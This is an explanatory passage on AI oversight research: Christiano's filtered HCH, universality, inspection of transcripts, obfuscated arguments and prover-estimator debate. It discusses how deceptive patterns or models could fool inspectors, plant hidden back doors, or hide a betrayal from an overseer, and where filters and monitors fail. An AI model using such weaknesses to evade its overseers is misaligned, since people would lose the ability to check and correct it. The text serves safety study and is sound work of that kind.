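In his 2018 plan for security amplification, Christiano thought that voting and splitting messages would probably also deal with patterns that spread, since both can be applied to groups of copies. But he found the subject confusing and said the biggest thing missing was tools for analysing it. The 2019 proposal adds a *filter*. Before a node returns an answer, other copies examine the *transcript* of the questions, subquestions and answers that led to it. The table shows how this might work for the plan to manage Hugh's car.

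| Step | What the copies receive | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | "How should I manage my car this year?" | A plan and the transcript behind it |
| First check | The transcript, and the question of what would best help someone decide whether it is harmful | "The plan deletes the garage's messages before Hugh can read them." |
| Second check | The transcript, the reply from the first check, and the question of whether the transcript is harmful | "Yes" |
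| Vote | The results of running the check three times | The symbol ⟂ in place of the plan |

The inspectors treat the whole transcript as untrusted, whereas the copies who did the original work could trust what their helpers told them. The inspectors also get a different question, which gives them a reason to ask whether Hugh would still be able to object. Nobody asked the copies who scored the plans about that.

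Christiano calls a tree that works this way *filtered HCH*. Its inspectors also use filtered HCH, so other copies inspect them in turn. If each inspection needs ten times as much computation as the work it examines, three layers of inspection need 1,110 times as much as the original work, and more if each check is run three times. At some point the designers would have to stop adding layers, leaving the last one uninspected.

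Suppose that a computation of size n turns harmful by chance with probability ε, and that a check needs kn. The check is k times as large, so it goes wrong with probability of about kε. The majority of three checks then goes wrong with probability of about

3(kε)²

With ε at one in a million and k at 10, the chance that the majority goes wrong is three in ten billion, so the filter is far more reliable than the work it inspects. But if a check needs 600 times as much computation as the work, the majority goes wrong slightly more than once in a million, and the filter is no longer more reliable than the work. Voting works better here than for most questions put to HCH, because "Is this harmful?" has only two possible answers.

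This calculation covers only failures by chance. Christiano needed a further argument to deal with patterns that fool all three sets of inspectors.

### Knowing whatever the pattern knows

That argument relies on universality. Christiano reasoned that if a pattern in the tree is trying to deceive the user, it must in some sense know why the deception could work. An inspecting tree that knows everything the pattern knows will also know this and can reject the answer.

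Suppose a program designs a computer with a hidden back door that would let an attacker take control. If the back door would work and the program designed it for that purpose, a universal overseer also knows about it. The overseer may study this particular program and doesn't have to know everything that *any* program could know. Christiano hoped it would need only slightly more computing power than the program.

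To make this precise, he compared two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third person. Let E[X] be that person's estimate of some quantity X, such as whether an attacker will take over the computer. Let E₁[X] be the overseer's estimate and E₂[X] the program's. The overseer *dominates* the program if, for every such X and any information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

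When an overseer dominates a program, anyone who hears both estimates should adopt the overseer's. For example, if the overseer estimates the risk of a takeover at 2 per cent and the program estimates it at 90 per cent, that person should go with 2 per cent. An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation it might have to judge.

This condition is demanding because the person must also trust the overseer over their own beliefs, so the overseer has to know everything relevant that the person knows. Christiano noted that an overseer run by someone else can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that they know everything he does. Tight limits on what each copy may read make this harder, because they remove know-how such as the ability to translate a whole sentence. Christiano's fallback was to ask whether the overseer looks universal to someone who also lacks the knowledge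 the overseer is missing. When Dai questioned this, Christiano gave the example of being told that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to be safe. He would find that reassuring, even though the AI might cause a disaster that a chemist could have predicted.

It is also unclear what a pattern believes, because a habit that spreads through a billion copies of Hugh can't report its beliefs as a single copy can. One critic argued that nobody can infer an irrational agent's beliefs from its behaviour without assumptions about how it is irrational. Christiano replied that the overseer should dominate the beliefs that *any* reasonable method would assign to the pattern, so nobody has to choose the right method. He admitted that the vaguest part of the definition was which methods count as reasonable.

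The habit of stating assumptions is an even harder case, because it contains no knowledge. It spreads because copies who adopted other versions listened to criticism and dropped them. For such cases, Christiano proposed applying universality to the entire process, including the selection that produced the result. But then the inspectors would have to understand how one habit replaced the others in many branches, which they couldn't learn from a single node's transcript. Hubinger raised a related problem for trained models. Training might turn a search for ways to betray the user into something like a fixed table of actions. Since a table doesn't appear to contain beliefs, an overseer could dominate it and still miss the betrayal. The overseer would therefore have to understand the whole training process as well as the finished model.

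### Whether inspection keeps up with the tree

A larger tree gives harmful patterns more opportunities to arise, but it also has more copies who can look for them. If one copy in a thousand does this, a tree of a trillion copies has a billion inspectors. If Christiano is right that deliberate defences use computing power more efficiently than accidental threats, the inspectors' advantage should increase as the tree grows.

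That advantage is less certain against a pattern that has begun to act like an agent, because the copies who carry it also use their computing power deliberately. Christiano hoped that only a small part of the tree could turn harmful in this way, and that a smaller filtered tree, in which such a pattern could not arise, could detect it. Shah found this part of the proposal particularly hard to understand and wanted a concrete example of a harmful process running on top of people who each read only safe messages.

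Udell describes a simpler version of the filter under the name "thought policing". Each node gets a second copy who examines its transcript and research history for signs of misalignment, and the tree removes any node that looks suspicious. Udell estimates that this would roughly double the resources the tree needs.

That estimate is plausible if each inspector reads only what one node read and wrote. Reading the full transcript behind every answer would take much longer. In the tree with ten levels and 1.1 billion nodes, a record from the lowest level belongs to its own transcript and to those of the nine nodes above it. Inspectors would have to read about 11 billion records, nearly ten times as many as the tree produced. If Udell's inspectors each read only one node's record, they would probably catch a copy who had decided to lie about a clutch. They would be much less likely to catch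 the habit of stating assumptions, which looks like good practice in any single node.

Removing a node also leaves its question unanswered. The node above can ask a new copy, but that copy is also Hugh. If the question itself caused the first copy to fall into the pattern, the second will probably fall into it too.

### Inspectors with the same weaknesses

An attractor spreads because it seems natural to Hugh, so it may seem natural to an inspector who is also Hugh. As with attacks, adding more votes won't solve this.

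The inspectors have some advantages over the copies they inspect, since designers can tell them to be suspicious and give them information the copies never saw. One later account of the filter, written under Hubinger's guidance, gives the example of a tree that measures social welfare and finds that turning everyone's skin blue would raise all its scores. A board of people is puzzled but approves the plan because the tree has always been right. The filter rejects it after consulting health data and centuries of literature about how people feel about changes to their bodies.

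The story illustrates well why inspectors should look beyond the measures they are checking, but it assumes they would think of the right place to look. Its author conceded that the filter had no formal definition and said "I would barely say it exists". A commenter asked how it was any better than telling the people in charge to be careful with plans that might go wrong. Universality is supposed to make it better, because a careful person can still overlook information available to the tree. Without universality, the filter is mostly a second check by the same person.

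Steiner expected a similar gap in tools that look inside a trained model. These tools might detect a computation that explicitly optimizes its messages to spread, but they might not help if the model had reached an attractor by faithfully imitating human reasoning, because the model would appear to be working as intended.

Inspection can also spread the problem, because the inspectors have to read any argument in the transcript that turned a copy against the task, and it may turn them too. The first check adds another risk. It asks the tree to find whatever would most help someone judge the transcript, and that search can favour information that is persuasive for bad reasons. Shah pointed out that universality doesn't rule this out, since people may trust an overseer above all other sources because its arguments are convincing but wrong. Shah thought the plan was to prevent this by letting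 people read only messages from a small, safe set, and by using the filter. Relying on the filter would be circular if it needed the same protection.

Saunders suggested that before a node reads a message, two AI assistants could debate whether it is too manipulative for the node to see. But the person judging the debate might be manipulated as well. A commenter on Udell's proposal argued that in any debate, the winning move is to convince the judge by whatever means work. Redwood Research suggests that people could use debate and related methods to notice when models are spreading ideas to each other, or to ask a model beforehand to look for situations that would cause this, but cautions that these methods might not be robust.

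### A flaw that nobody can find

The inspectors could protect themselves by dividing up the transcript so that each reads only a few steps. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem that makes this much less useful. In an *obfuscated argument*, everyone may know there is a mistake, but nobody can tell which step it is in.

Suppose the tree claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. The tree splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that there is no divisor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, so an inspector knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But to find that claim, the inspector would have to factor the number, which is far too hard. Picking a range at random gives a one in 1,000 chance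 of being right. The tree can then split that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the inspector has to guess again.

In this example, the quick test settles the question anyway. Most questions that people would put to HCH have no such test, so a false argument of this kind can look exactly like a true one. Each claim about a range is very probably correct, so an inspector who sees only one will approve it. If an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37 per cent.

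This is worse than the difficulties in Ought's film review experiment, where someone who had read the whole review knew what the judges had missed, because more context doesn't help here. A filter that rejects only transcripts with an identifiable flaw would let obfuscated arguments through, and one that rejects every transcript it can't fully explain would discard a lot of good work.

### Letting the sceptic be uncertain

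*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing who has to find the flaw. It notes that obfuscation arose on its own in Barnes's earlier experiments, which suggests that debaters may tend towards it in some settings. An earlier solution, by some of the same researchers, made the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check. This removes the problem but gives up the main benefit of splitting, since the argument may be enormous.

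In the new method, a *prover* makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. An *estimator* gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. If the prover can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, the estimator wins.

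For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no divisor. Together, these estimates imply about one false claim among the 1,000, so they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. Suppose the prover's score is the truth minus the estimate. If the prover picks a range at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. The average gain is zero, so a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't profit from hiding it.

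Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

Checking 1,000 ranges for factors is not a stable way to argue that a number is prime, even if the number is prime. If the estimator lowers the probability of each claim from 100 to 99.9 per cent, the conclusion becomes doubtful, but the prover can show only that each estimate is wrong by 0.1 percentage points. An argument whose conclusion follows if at least 600 of 1,000 software tests would pass is stable, because the same reduction still leaves an expected 999 passes. The prover needs only one stable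 argument, but some true claims may have none that anyone can find efficiently. The method rejects those claims, which limits its usefulness but does not make it less safe.

The first version of the proof contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the theorem by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

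Other assumptions make the result harder to apply to Christiano's filter. The proof treats human judgments as correct at the lowest level, so it doesn't protect against weaknesses that all copies of Hugh share. It covers only questions for which someone could in principle check a proof of either answer, and nobody has shown that "Is this transcript harmful?" is such a question. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over a range of questions, but a single harmful answer might cause a disaster.

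The estimator also has to be tailored to its opponent, the prover. The proof builds it by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which only works once the prover's strategy is fixed. Researchers could approximate this when they train two models against each other, but a copy of Hugh with fifteen minutes and no memory of earlier rounds can't practise. This kind of filter would therefore work better for the trained model than for the ideal tree. The filter would have to return ⟂ whenever the prover had no stable argument that a transcript was harmless, and nobody knows how often that would happen.
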